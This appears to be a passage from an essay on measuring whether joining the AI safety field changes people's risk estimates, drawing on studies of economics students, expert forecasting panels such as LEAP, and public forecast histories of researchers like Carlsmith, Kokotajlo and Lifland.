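Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, first measured the gap between economics majors and other students with a prisoner's dilemma played for real money. Two players each chose to cooperate or defect. Each got $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got $3 and the other got nothing, so a player always earned more by defecting. Economics majors defected in 60.4% of their choices and other students in 38.8%. The gap narrowed to about 17 points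 after the researchers allowed for sex, year of study and the version of the game.

To look for an effect of teaching, they compared students at different stages. In games where players could not make promises, non-economists defected 53.7% of the time in their first two years and 40.2% in their last two. For economics majors, the rates were 73.7% and 70.0%. Other students seem to become more cooperative with age while economics majors don't, but the students in each year were different people, so the pattern could also come from who stayed in economics and who switched to it.

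Their other test surveyed students in two introductory economics classes and an astronomy class in September, and the same students again in December. The questions were about honesty, such as whether the students would tell a supplier that it had forgotten to bill them for a computer. One of the economics teachers specialised in game theory and stressed the prisoner's dilemma, while the other specialised in the economic development of Maoist China. More students moved towards dishonest answers in the game theorist's class than in the other economics class, and the fewest in astronomy. According to Etzioni's *Moral Effects of Economic Teaching* (2015), 38.25% of economics students became less likely to report the billing error, compared with 23.3% of astronomy students.

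The astronomy class shows that economics teaching may not explain all of the 38% of economics students who became less honest, since 23% of students also did after a term of astronomy. Like the Gates interviews, the test is weakened by counting how many students moved in one direction and ignoring how far. Frank and colleagues called their evidence that teaching causes the gap "clearly less compelling" than their evidence that the gap exists.

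Conversable Economist's *Maybe Studying Economics Does Not Make You Selfish* (2024) points out another problem with surveys of this kind. A class might make students more willing to admit selfish motives without making them act more selfishly. The same could happen with p(doom). A newcomer who privately thought 20% but said 5% for fear of sounding absurd may start saying 20% after a fellowship where everyone gives numbers like that.

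Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, studied real decisions instead. Every student at the University of Zurich had to choose each semester whether to give a few francs to two funds, one for needy students and one for foreign students. The records covered 28,586 students and 96,783 decisions over five semesters. Economics students gave to at least one fund 61.8% of the time, compared with 68.7% for other students.

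New students made their first choice before attending any lectures, so the records contain a baseline. In that first choice, 68.0% of economics students gave, compared with 72.8% of other students, so this gap came from selection at entry.

Among students further on in their degrees the gap was much wider, at 56.1% against 69.9%. Teaching may not explain this, because students had to pass an exam to reach the later stage, many failed, and those who passed may have been less generous all along. Frey and Meier therefore used a fixed-effects model, which compares each student only with the same student in other semesters. The model can use only the 7,129 students who changed their decision at least once, since those who always or never gave provide no information about change. In this comparison, further semesters or later stages of economics had no statistically significant effect on giving.

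Students chose between business economics and political economics (what most countries call economics) after about two years. Before that choice, 61% of the future business students gave to at least one fund, compared with 73% of the future political economists. The selection effect seen at the start therefore came almost entirely from business students.

In the fixed-effects model, students outside economics became more likely to give after their first decision, while economics students did not. Frey and Meier saw no sign of indoctrination in this, because the economics students had not become less generous. But they did fall behind the other students, which could be a sign of indoctrination if the other students show what would have happened without economics. Yet in the raw percentages the gap narrowed at first, so the result is too uncertain to overturn Frey and Meier's conclusion.

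Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, ran a similar study at the University of Washington, where students registering for classes could give $3 each to WashPIRG, a left-leaning activist group, and Affordable Tuition Now, which lobbied on student fees. Bauman wrote in The New York Times (2011) that the study covered 8,743 students and that about 10% gave to each group in a given quarter. In a passage quoted by the blog Overcoming Bias, he reported that 5% of economics majors gave to WashPIRG, compared with 8% of other arts and sciences majors. For Affordable Tuition Now, the figures were 10% and almost 15%.

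Bauman and Rose had data on when each student took microeconomics and whether they donated before and after. Economics majors were less generous than other students, but taking economics courses did not reduce their giving. Non-majors who took economics did become less likely to donate.

The blog Offsetting Behaviour questioned whether these donations measured generosity, since a generous student might think an activist group does harm. Bauman, on his site Standup Economist, accepted the criticism for WashPIRG but thought it weaker for the tuition group. If the criticism is right, the courses might have changed what non-majors believed about lobbying without changing their generosity. The EA Survey's cause ratings have the same ambiguity, since someone can rate AI risk higher as a cause without raising their p(doom).

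*Does studying economics make you selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2024) covers four intermediate microeconomics courses with different content. The researchers measured students' selfishness through experiments and asked what they believed about other people and public policy. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among the students who took economics, like the earlier correction for period effects.

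Girardi and colleagues found that economics courses had no discernible effect on selfishness among students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, or on how selfish the students thought other people were, whatever the course taught. On policy, they found only that economics might make students somewhat less opposed to highly restrictive immigration rules. In *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*, Girardi concluded cautiously that "maybe" economics doesn't have these effects.

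| Study | What it followed | Different at the start? | Changed by courses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and colleagues | Honesty answers over one term, with an astronomy class | No test against other students | Yes, most in the game theorist's class |
| Frey and Meier | Donations over five semesters | Yes, mainly business students | No |
| Bauman and Rose | Donations before and after economics classes | Yes, for majors | Yes for non-majors, no for majors |
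| Girardi and colleagues | Experiments and opinions, with a comparison group | Removed by the design | No discernible effect |

The findings are most consistent on selection. Both donation studies found that economics majors were already less generous before teaching could explain it. The findings differ on whether courses change students, perhaps partly because the studies took their baselines at different stages. Frank and colleagues surveyed beginners, and Bauman and Rose found a change among non-majors who took economics. Girardi and colleagues studied students in intermediate courses, who had probably already taken introductory economics. If most of the change happens when people first study the subject, a baseline taken at the intermediate stage would miss it.

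The Harvard audience fits this pattern, since the people who knew least changed their views most. So does Gates's tentative impression that the interviews had a more lasting effect on researchers who were new to AI safety. The arguments could therefore have a large effect on people who encounter them for the first time, even if a survey of applicants to an advanced AI safety fellowship finds little change.

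*Does Economics Make you Selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2019) also lists possible mechanisms, including cognitive dissonance reduction, or adjusting one's attitudes to fit one's choices. Someone who gave up a well-paid job to work on AI safety would feel foolish thinking the risk was 1%. Dissonance reduction would raise estimates after people join even if they learned nothing new, and would affect people who took a job in the field more than people who only read about it.

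### Comparing people who got in with people who nearly did

MATS, a research programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, and ARENA, a technical training course, both select their participants. Their rejected applicants provide a comparison group, which the economics researchers had to search for. These applicants were interested enough to apply and had probably read much the same material as the participants.

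Comparing everyone admitted with everyone rejected would still mislead, because organisers may choose people who are better informed or more worried. Comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff is safer. If reviewers score applications from 0 to 100 and admit everyone with 70 or more, applicants with 69 and 71 differ mostly by luck, such as which reviewer read the form. If the risk estimates of borderline entrants rise from 15% to 20% over the next year, and those of borderline rejects rise from 14% to 17%, the programme accounts for about two points of the entrants' five-point rise, and the other three would have happened anyway.

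This design, called regression discontinuity, measures the effect only on people near the cut-off. The effect may differ for applicants who score 95, since they may have already made up their minds. The design also depends on reviewers not raising a favoured applicant's score from 69 to 70.

A lottery is better still. Organisers could admit the strongest applicants, reject the weakest, and draw lots for the remaining places among the other acceptable applicants. The winners and losers would then be alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. This is hard to arrange if organisers believe they can tell good candidates apart, but they lose little by drawing lots among applicants with close scores.

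Some winners won't turn up, and some losers will find another way in. An applicant whom MATS rejects might go to ARENA. Researchers should therefore compare everyone who won with everyone who lost, then scale up the difference:

effect of attending
= (winners' mean − losers' mean) / (share of winners who attended − share of losers who attended a similar programme)

Suppose a year later winners average 24% and losers 21%. If 90% of the winners attended, and 30% of the losers attended something similar, the estimated effect of attending is 3 / (0.9 − 0.3), or five percentage points. The calculation assumes that winning or losing affects people's risk estimates only through attendance. That assumption would fail if, for example, being rejected made some applicants angry enough to dismiss AI safety.

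Applicants who don't get a place must also keep answering the surveys. They have little reason to help the organisers who turned them down, so it would be better to ask on the application form for permission to follow up, and to have someone outside the programme do it. Even then, the result would apply to one programme, and it wouldn't show how five years of working in the field affects a person's estimate.

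### What happens before the application

A study that first surveys people when they apply counts any earlier change of mind as selection at entry. An example is a student whose views changed while reading essays about AI risk for two years before taking a job in the field. Surveying people earlier would help, for instance when students sign up for a university group or an open introductory course such as those run by BlueDot Impact.

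Suppose 100 students join a university reading group, and their AI risk estimates average 8% at sign-up. A year later, 20 of them apply to a fellowship, and their estimates average 15%. If the application form is the only baseline for those 20, the whole seven-point gap looks like selection from the group. But if the same 20 averaged 12% in the sign-up survey, four points were selection and three were change during the year.

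Applicants to an AI safety programme also have a reason to please the people who will choose them. Few would expect a p(doom) of 0.1% to help their application, and some would report a higher number than they believe. That exaggerates selection at entry and hides any later rise in their estimates. Organisers can put the question on a separate form and promise that the selectors won't see it. To measure the effect, they could put the question on the main form for a random half of applicants and on the confidential form for the rest. If the averages were 22% on the main form and 17% on the confidential one, the main-form answers would be about five points too high.

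The hardest problem is that people may apply because their estimates are already rising. Someone whose estimate was 5% in 2022, 10% in 2023 and 15% in 2024 might then apply, join, and reach 20% in 2025. A before-and-after survey would show a five-point rise after joining, but the estimate was already rising by five points a year. Comparing newcomers with people outside the field who also gave 15% in 2024 doesn't solve this. If the outsiders' estimates stayed at 15% throughout, the five-point difference in 2025 would look like an effect of joining.

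Regression to the mean can make joining seem to calm people, while a steady rise in estimates can make it seem to alarm them. People who join in the middle of such a rise go on giving higher answers afterward, even if joining had no effect. Asking people twice, a year apart, before they apply would help researchers distinguish the two, since a trend, unlike noise, doesn't change direction at random.

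Admitting applicants by lottery handles both problems, because the losers' risk estimates were rising as fast as the winners' when they applied, and their answers were as noisy. Applicants just below an admission cut-off are nearly as good a comparison group. Researchers who have neither group could match each entrant with an outsider who gave the same estimates in both earlier years, but they would first have to find outsiders who were becoming more worried and still didn't apply.

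## Experts asked twice

A comparison group can show how much people's estimates change when they don't join the field, but only if its members answer at least twice. Most surveys of AI experts question a new sample each time. Three projects went back to the same people: a 2019 re-survey of machine-learning researchers, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. None set out to recruit people about to enter AI safety, but they can still give an idea of how much individuals' estimates tend to change and how many people a study needs to detect those changes.

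### The 2016 respondents three years later

In mid-2016, 352 machine-learning researchers answered the first AI Impacts survey. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to all of them again in late 2019, as reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Of the 84 who replied, 49 (14% of the original group) gave forecasts that the team could match with their 2016 answers.

The main question was when high-level machine intelligence would exist. Some respondents named the years by which they thought it 10%, 50% and 90% likely, while others gave the probability that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. Zhang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and combined the curves into one for the group. The year in which the combined curve reached 50% moved from 2062 to 2076.

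The group expected to wait 46 years in 2016 and 57 years in 2019, but this shift was not statistically significant. The researchers used randomisation tests, which shuffle answers between the two surveys many times and count how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one.

Testing each question format separately gave a less clear result. The p-value was 0.03 for people who had given probabilities for fixed dates, meaning that chance alone would produce a shift that large about three times in 100. It was 0.86 for people who had named years. With two tests, there is about a 6% chance that at least one p-value will be 0.03 or lower by luck, so the first result is only a hint that some people had come to expect a longer wait.

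Forty-nine people are too few to rule out a substantial change. As a rule of thumb, a study that asks the same people twice has an 80% chance of detecting an average shift only if the shift is at least

smallest detectable shift ≈ 2.8 × SD / √n

where n is the number of people and SD is the standard deviation of their individual changes. Suppose the question had been about p(doom), and individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 49 people, the average would have had to move by about 6 points. Between 2023 and 2024 the mean answer to the general AI Impacts risk question rose by about 2 points. A study would need around 440 matched people to detect a shift of that size reliably.

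The experts who answered again may also have differed from those who didn't. Of those who answered, 14% took their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of non-respondents, and researchers educated in Asia tend to expect advanced AI sooner. This fits the 2016 forecasts, in which the matched group gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2062 and the whole sample by 2058. But when Zhang and colleagues considered all the demographic variables together, none of them significantly predicted who replied.

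### Milestones and new respondents

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2018. These new respondents and the 2016 sample form a repeated cross-section, which can be compared with the panel.

The two methods' results differ most clearly for milestones such as writing a bestselling novel or winning at Atari games. The new respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 sample for 13 of 18 milestones, and their 50% date for a *New York Times* bestseller was 24.7 years earlier. The 41 people whose milestone forecasts could be matched showed no significant change overall, though those who named years gave somewhat later dates than in 2016 (p = 0.041).

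Researchers appeared more impressed by AI progress in the second sample than in the first, but the people who answered twice had not moved that way. New authors with different expectations could explain the gap. It could also be noise, since fewer than ten people had answered twice about any one milestone, and even the difference between the two full samples was significant on only some tests.

The wording of the question also changed. Respondents in 2016 estimated when a milestone would be feasible for a well-resourced laboratory, while those in 2019 estimated when someone would achieve it and make it public. The second date should be the same or later. The new wording could therefore explain why the matched group gave later dates, but it makes the new respondents' earlier dates more surprising.

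The 2019 survey did include the question about an "extremely bad" long-run impact, which is close to p(doom). The median answer was 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019 and 5% again in 2023. Zhang and colleagues pooled the new and re-contacted respondents for this question, so their paper doesn't show whether the people who answered twice had become less worried. They could probably still find out, because the 2016 survey included the same question.

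### The later AI Impacts rounds

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time inviting researchers who had published recently. In 2022 it wrote to authors at the NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 738 people answered. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to about 20,000 people.

The longer list of venues probably made little difference, because respondents from the old and new ones had similar opinions. Even with a fixed list, the group surveyed would change, because different people publish at the same conference each year. AI Impacts found that researchers who had studied in Asia gave higher median estimates of extinction risk than others and were less likely to respond. If their share of authors grows, the survey's average can rise without anyone changing their mind.

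Many researchers must have received invitations in more than one year, so AI Impacts may already have a larger panel than the one from 2019. Suppose 10,000 people were on both the 2023 and 2024 lists. If 15% of them answered in 2023, matching that year's overall response rate, and 24% of those answered again, as in the 2019 re-survey, 360 people would have answered twice.

AI Impacts assigns its three risk wordings at random, so only about 135 of the 360 would have seen the same wording both times (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 37.5%). But almost everyone answers the question about an "extremely bad" impact, so a matched analysis of that question could use nearly all 360. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the 2022 analysis also matched some respondents to their 2016 answers.

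Such a panel would consist mostly of people outside AI safety. In 2023, 10.3% of respondents said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, and AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper limit on the share who belong to the AI safety community. The others would be a useful comparison group, though few of them would have later joined the field.

### Months of debate in the 2022 tournament

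Zhang and colleagues left their respondents alone for three years, whereas the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was designed to change participants' minds. It brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who made forecasts alone, then discussed them, first in teams of only experts or only superforecasters and later in mixed teams. The organisers rewarded participants for explanations that made others' forecasts more accurate. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

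According to the organisers, the two groups had barely converged after these months of discussion, and they disagreed most about AI. Their closing medians for extinction from AI were 3% and 0.38%, about an eightfold difference. If strong arguments alone could move well-informed people a long way, these discussions should have shown some sign of it, because both groups had time, an audience and a reason to listen.

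Individuals can change their estimates a great deal without the two groups converging, though. If everyone's odds had doubled during the tournament, the experts would have gone from about 1.5% to 3% and the superforecasters from about 0.19% to 0.38%, so the experts' estimate would still have been about eight times the superforecasters'. Measuring the effect of debate on individuals requires each person's first and last estimates, preferably in log-odds.

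Some estimates also came from few people. Only five AI experts, compared with 27 to 32 superforecasters, forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. If one of those five changed their mind, the experts' median could shift noticeably.

Disagreeing carried less risk in the tournament than it does in an AI safety job. A superforecaster who remained unconvinced lost nothing and returned to ordinary forecasting afterward. Someone who works in the field hears similar arguments from colleagues for years, and may find it awkward to be the only person in the office with an estimate of 0.4%. The participants had also signed up for a contest about catastrophic risks, and many of the experts probably knew the main arguments already. In Kestin and Soares's Harvard audience, people who already knew a lot changed their views much less than those who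 knew little. So the tournament is evidence that argument seldom greatly changes the minds of people who already have a considered view, but it is weaker evidence about newcomers.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to survey its members roughly every month for at least three years. Each survey has five or six forecasting questions. Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three waves: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

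To recruit experts, Murphy and colleagues built lists of 4,013 prominent people, of whom 280 (7%) completed a survey. In Wave 1, 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people invited. The definition of ties was broad and included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk. When Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents less weight to correct for the difference, the main results hardly changed.

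Most people who joined stayed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected between mid-August and mid-September. Murphy and colleagues report that expert responses fell 23% between the first two waves. This doesn't fit the other figures, because it implies about 360 experts in Wave 1, more than had completed any wave. The fall was probably 18% at most. Another 4% were missing in Wave 3.

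Experts receive about $167 for each survey they complete, up to $2,000 a year, and the institute also pays prizes for accuracy. These payments may be part of the reason LEAP keeps people better than the other projects do. At most 399 experts and superforecasters answered Wave 1, and 264 of them answered Wave 8 about nine months later, so at least 66% returned.

### What changed between Wave 1 and Wave 8

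The repeated question used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each panellist divided 100% probability among the levels AI might reach by 2040, from which an expected level can be calculated.

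The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026.

| Group | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 equals moving 10 percentage points of probability from Level 7 to Level 9. That is a modest revision for nine months in which AI systems improved a great deal. Among all participants, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

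The average rise of 0.20 is unlikely to be chance. The 74%, 15% and 11% suggest that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.9. If around 200 of the 264 were experts, the standard error of their average change would be about 0.06, about a third of the rise.

The individual changes are harder to interpret. Suppose every expert's real opinion rose by exactly 0.20, and the rest of the variation, with a standard deviation of 0.9, was measurement error. About 19% of people would still appear to rise by more than a level, and 9% would appear to fall by more than a level. The real split, with 15% rising and 11% falling, is close to that. Some of these people might have thought hard about AI and reached new conclusions, or their changes might mostly be measurement error around a small, general rise.

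The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. This is interesting because the groups had barely converged in an earlier tournament. Debate may explain the change, but the superforecasters may also have responded more strongly to events or been influenced by the panel itself. The institute published the Wave 1 results in November 2025, and its design lets panellists compare their forecasts with everyone else's. Superforecasters who saw that the experts expected more from AI may have moved towards them. Survey researchers use the term panel conditioning for cases where taking part in a panel changes the answers its members give later.

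The public's answers could serve as a rough comparison group. If the same news moved experts and the public equally, then 0.07 of the experts' 0.20 is a period effect and the other 0.13 comes from something particular to experts. That assumption is doubtful because experts follow AI more closely and should react to more of the news.

Expected impact also differs from expected harm. Someone might move from Level 8 to Level 9 because she now expects AI to cure most cancers, or because she now expects it to end civilisation. Superforecasters' estimates of AI's impact rose more than experts' did, but superforecasters were also more optimistic about its effect on the United States. In Wave 8, about 70% of them predicted a positive effect over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

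### A question about catastrophe, asked once

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports each panellist's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The institute asked the question in Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid.

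This question is much closer to p(doom) than one about impact, although it leaves out futures in which people survive but lose control. It is also a proper baseline, because the institute knows who gave each answer and can ask them again. Murphy and colleagues planned to start repeating earlier questions in the panel's second year, which began in mid-2026. Wave 10, in June and July, was about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers subjects such as life expectancy and economic growth, and reports no second round of the catastrophe question.

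In a repeat, the institute would also have to ask each panellist for an overall probability of catastrophe, or for the probability of each scenario, because the published estimates are conditional on how fast AI progresses. Suppose a panellist puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% if progress is slow, 5% if it is moderate and 10% if it is rapid. In 2026 she thinks these scenarios are 30%, 45% and 25% likely, so her overall estimate is about 5.4%. By 2027 she thinks they are 15%, 40% and 45% likely, which raises it to 6.8%. Her three conditional answers are the same in both years, so comparing only those would show no change. The institute couldn't get the scenario probabilities from the Wave 1 scenario question, because it concerned how other panellists would vote.

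### Why three waves are better than two

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that LEAP's repeated questioning may help distinguish genuine updating from noise. Two waves aren't enough to do this without outside information about how noisy the question is. A correlation of 0.6 between people's first and second answers, for example, could mean that their opinions changed or that the question measures opinions badly.

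With three waves, the pattern of correlations can separate the two. Call the correlation between the first and second answers r₁₂, and so on. If noise is equally large in every wave, the reliability of the question is

reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃

Real changes of mind accumulate, so they make people's first and third answers less alike than answers from neighbouring waves. Noise in the question lowers the correlation by the same amount after two years as after one. If opinions were perfectly stable and neighbouring waves correlated at 0.6, the first and third waves would also correlate at 0.6. Suppose they correlate at 0.45 instead. The reliability is then 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.45, or 0.8, and people's real opinions in neighbouring waves correlate at 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75.

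The method assumes that errors in different waves are unrelated. Panellists who remember and repeat their last answer would break that assumption, and remembering is easier after a month than after a year. The method also assumes that a person's change between the second and third waves doesn't depend on their earlier change. Someone whose worry is rising steadily, like the applicant whose estimate went up by five points a year, breaks this second assumption.

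LEAP could apply this to its catastrophe question by asking it three times, perhaps a year apart. The result would describe prominent AI experts in general. Few of them are likely to enter AI safety while the panel runs, and those already in the field joined before their first recorded answer. If 1% of the 339 experts moved into AI safety each year, about ten would have moved after three years. Under the earlier assumption about individual changes, a group of ten would reveal only a shift of about 13 points or more.

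## Rebuilding individual paths from public statements

Almost nobody answered a survey as they entered AI safety, but many people in the field have spent years giving risk estimates on forums, in podcasts and in interviews. A researcher can collect one person's dated statements and plot how that person's estimates changed. Repeating this for many people gives a rough panel based on what they said at the time rather than what they now remember thinking.

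### Collecting and coding the statements

Finding names is easy, since Wikipedia's article on p(doom) lists prominent people with a figure for each. The figures should come from the original post or interview, because a path needs several per person, each with its own date and wording. For every statement, the researcher would record:

- the exact words, with an archived copy of the page
- the date when the person said it, which may be months before a journalist quotes it
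- the outcome, the deadline and any condition
- whether the number is the person's own view or the output of a model
- whether the person is giving a current view or recalling an old one.

Even a small project can archive its sources. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists news that bears on forecasts about AI, and every item quotes an archived source.

The researcher then marks when the person joined the field. Ideally, whoever codes the statements doesn't know that date. Otherwise they could easily code a remark such as "pretty worried" as 10% if it came before joining and 30% if it came after.

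Timelines, or forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, belong on a separate graph from risk estimates, because someone can come to expect advanced AI ten years sooner without thinking it any more dangerous.

### Carlsmith's 5% by 2070

Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length about AI risk, describes his own path in the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He says he first heard of the subject in 2013 from someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. He laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and thought the argument strong enough to take seriously, and in 2017–18 he worked at the institute.

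Joe Carlsmith's first published estimate, in a 2021 report, put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%, an increase of at least 0.75 in log-odds.

In the essay, he explains why he decided the 5% was too low. He had also put the chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by 2070 at 65%. Together, the two numbers implied that if such systems did arrive, he would be about 92% confident that things would be fine (1 − 5/65). But when he imagined facing machines that outstrip humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more scared than that. So at least part of the change came from noticing an inconsistency in his own views, without any new outside information.

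Shorter timelines alone could also have raised Carlsmith's estimate, as they did for the invented panellist whose conditional answers stayed the same. If he had raised only the 65% figure, to 90%, his 5% would have become about 7%.

His path has no baseline, because his first recorded estimate comes about eight years after he heard of AI risk and about four years after he started at the institute. His estimate rose while he was in the field, but his views when he entered it are known only from memory.

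The gap is different for established researchers who change their minds in public. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 and told The New York Times that he had once thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so. In that account, he recalled his earlier view while announcing the new one. Both views concern timelines, not risk, and he has no obvious joining date because he didn't enter AI safety by taking a job in it.

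### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's timelines

The fullest public record of revisions is about timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, in April 2025. Some journalists later compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in a new one, which exaggerated how much the forecasters had changed their views. The project replied with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which listed both men's past median forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

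| Date of statement | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Most of the change in Kokotajlo's estimate came before he joined OpenAI in 2022. The size of the change is uncertain, because the 2070 figure is a guess based on his forecast on the website Metaculus of a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040. In November 2020 he also gave a 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030. That figure isn't in the table, and the point of no return may come before or after AGI.

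Even the date he joined OpenAI is unclear, since the list gives early 2022 in one entry and late 2022 in another. If he joined in early 2022, his median was still 2029 when he arrived and fell by two years during his first year there, but if he joined in late 2022, it fell as he arrived. Neither date marks his entry into the field, as he had been following AI since about 2013.

Employment can also leave gaps in a person's record. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI limited how freely Kokotajlo could speculate in public while he worked there. The list has no entry between December 2022 and November 2023, a period that included the release of GPT-4. The flat line at 2027 on the graph could mean that his view was stable or that he said little.

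Lifland's path is more relevant to selection and change of mind because he gives reasons. In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people interested in AI safety were "biased toward / selected for" them. By mid-2024 his median had moved from 2038 to 2035, and he thinks this was at least partly due to "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". It is impossible to tell whether he learned something from these people or gave their agreement too much weight, and he admits that he has forgotten exactly why he changed his mind.

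Lifland also influenced Kokotajlo. When Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, he said the main reason was an argument that Lifland and a colleague had developed. The gap between their medians shrank from 31 years in 2021 to 3 in April 2025, mostly because Lifland changed his.

Since then, both have moved their forecasts later at times and earlier at others. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They did so mainly because AI systems were completing longer software tasks sooner than either had expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened the forecasts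 slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

A larger revision came on 10 November, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. This milestone differs from both AGI and the automated coder, so the November forecast can't simply extend the lines in the table.

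None of these numbers is a p(doom), so a researcher would need a separate set of statements to tell whether either man had become more worried about extinction.

### Who ends up on the record

Public statements come from people whom others choose to quote or who have their own audience. A junior researcher whose estimate rose from 5% to 15% over three years probably left no public record of the change. Journalists may also prefer striking numbers, so people with several recorded estimates may have been unusually worried from the start.

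People also tend to speak publicly when they have changed their minds. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published forecasts of AI progress for the year. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed "much too conservative". Someone whose January forecasts still looked right in March would have had less reason to write a post.

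In an invented example, 100 researchers all start with a p(doom) of 30%. Later, 15 raise their estimate to 50%, 5 lower it to 10% and 80 keep theirs the same. The true average change is a rise of two points, but if only the 20 who changed their estimate write about it, the average recorded change is a rise of ten points. If the five who became less worried also leave the field without telling anyone, the average recorded rise is 20 points.

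A regular schedule helps, and in April the AI Futures Project said it planned to publish updates every quarter. But it rushed out its November post in response to METR's findings.

Numbers given in speech are often imprecise as well. In November 2025 Kokotajlo described "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though" as what he says these days, which summarizes his view fairly but is too imprecise to measure it well. An interviewee who answers "50%" may mean that nobody knows, or may want to alarm the audience. A move from 10% to 20% between two such interviews could reflect a changed view or only the speaker's mood.

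### Testing whether people move too much

If a researcher had many good paths, they could check whether the changes look like rational learning. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that doesn't require knowing what the person should have believed.

An estimate should already reflect the evidence someone expects to see. If people expect next year's news to raise their estimate from 10% to 15% on average, they should already be at 15%. The direction of a change can still be predictable. Carlsmith gives the example of someone on a river who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that it would kill them if it exists. Their risk of death is 8%. They will probably soon learn that the waterfall exists, which raises the risk to 10%, but there is a 20% chance they will learn that it doesn't, which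 lowers the risk to zero. The average is still 8%.

Augenblick and Rabin compare two quantities:

movement = the sum of (new estimate − old estimate)²
uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

For a rational person, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The reason is that, for a single step, the difference between them simplifies to

movement − fall in uncertainty = (1 − 2p) × (new estimate − p)

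where p is the old estimate. A rational person expects an average change of zero, so the expected difference is also zero.

An invented path might go from 10% to 30% and then to 20%. Its movement is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. Uncertainty rises by 0.07, from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the excess movement is 0.05 + 0.07 = 0.12.

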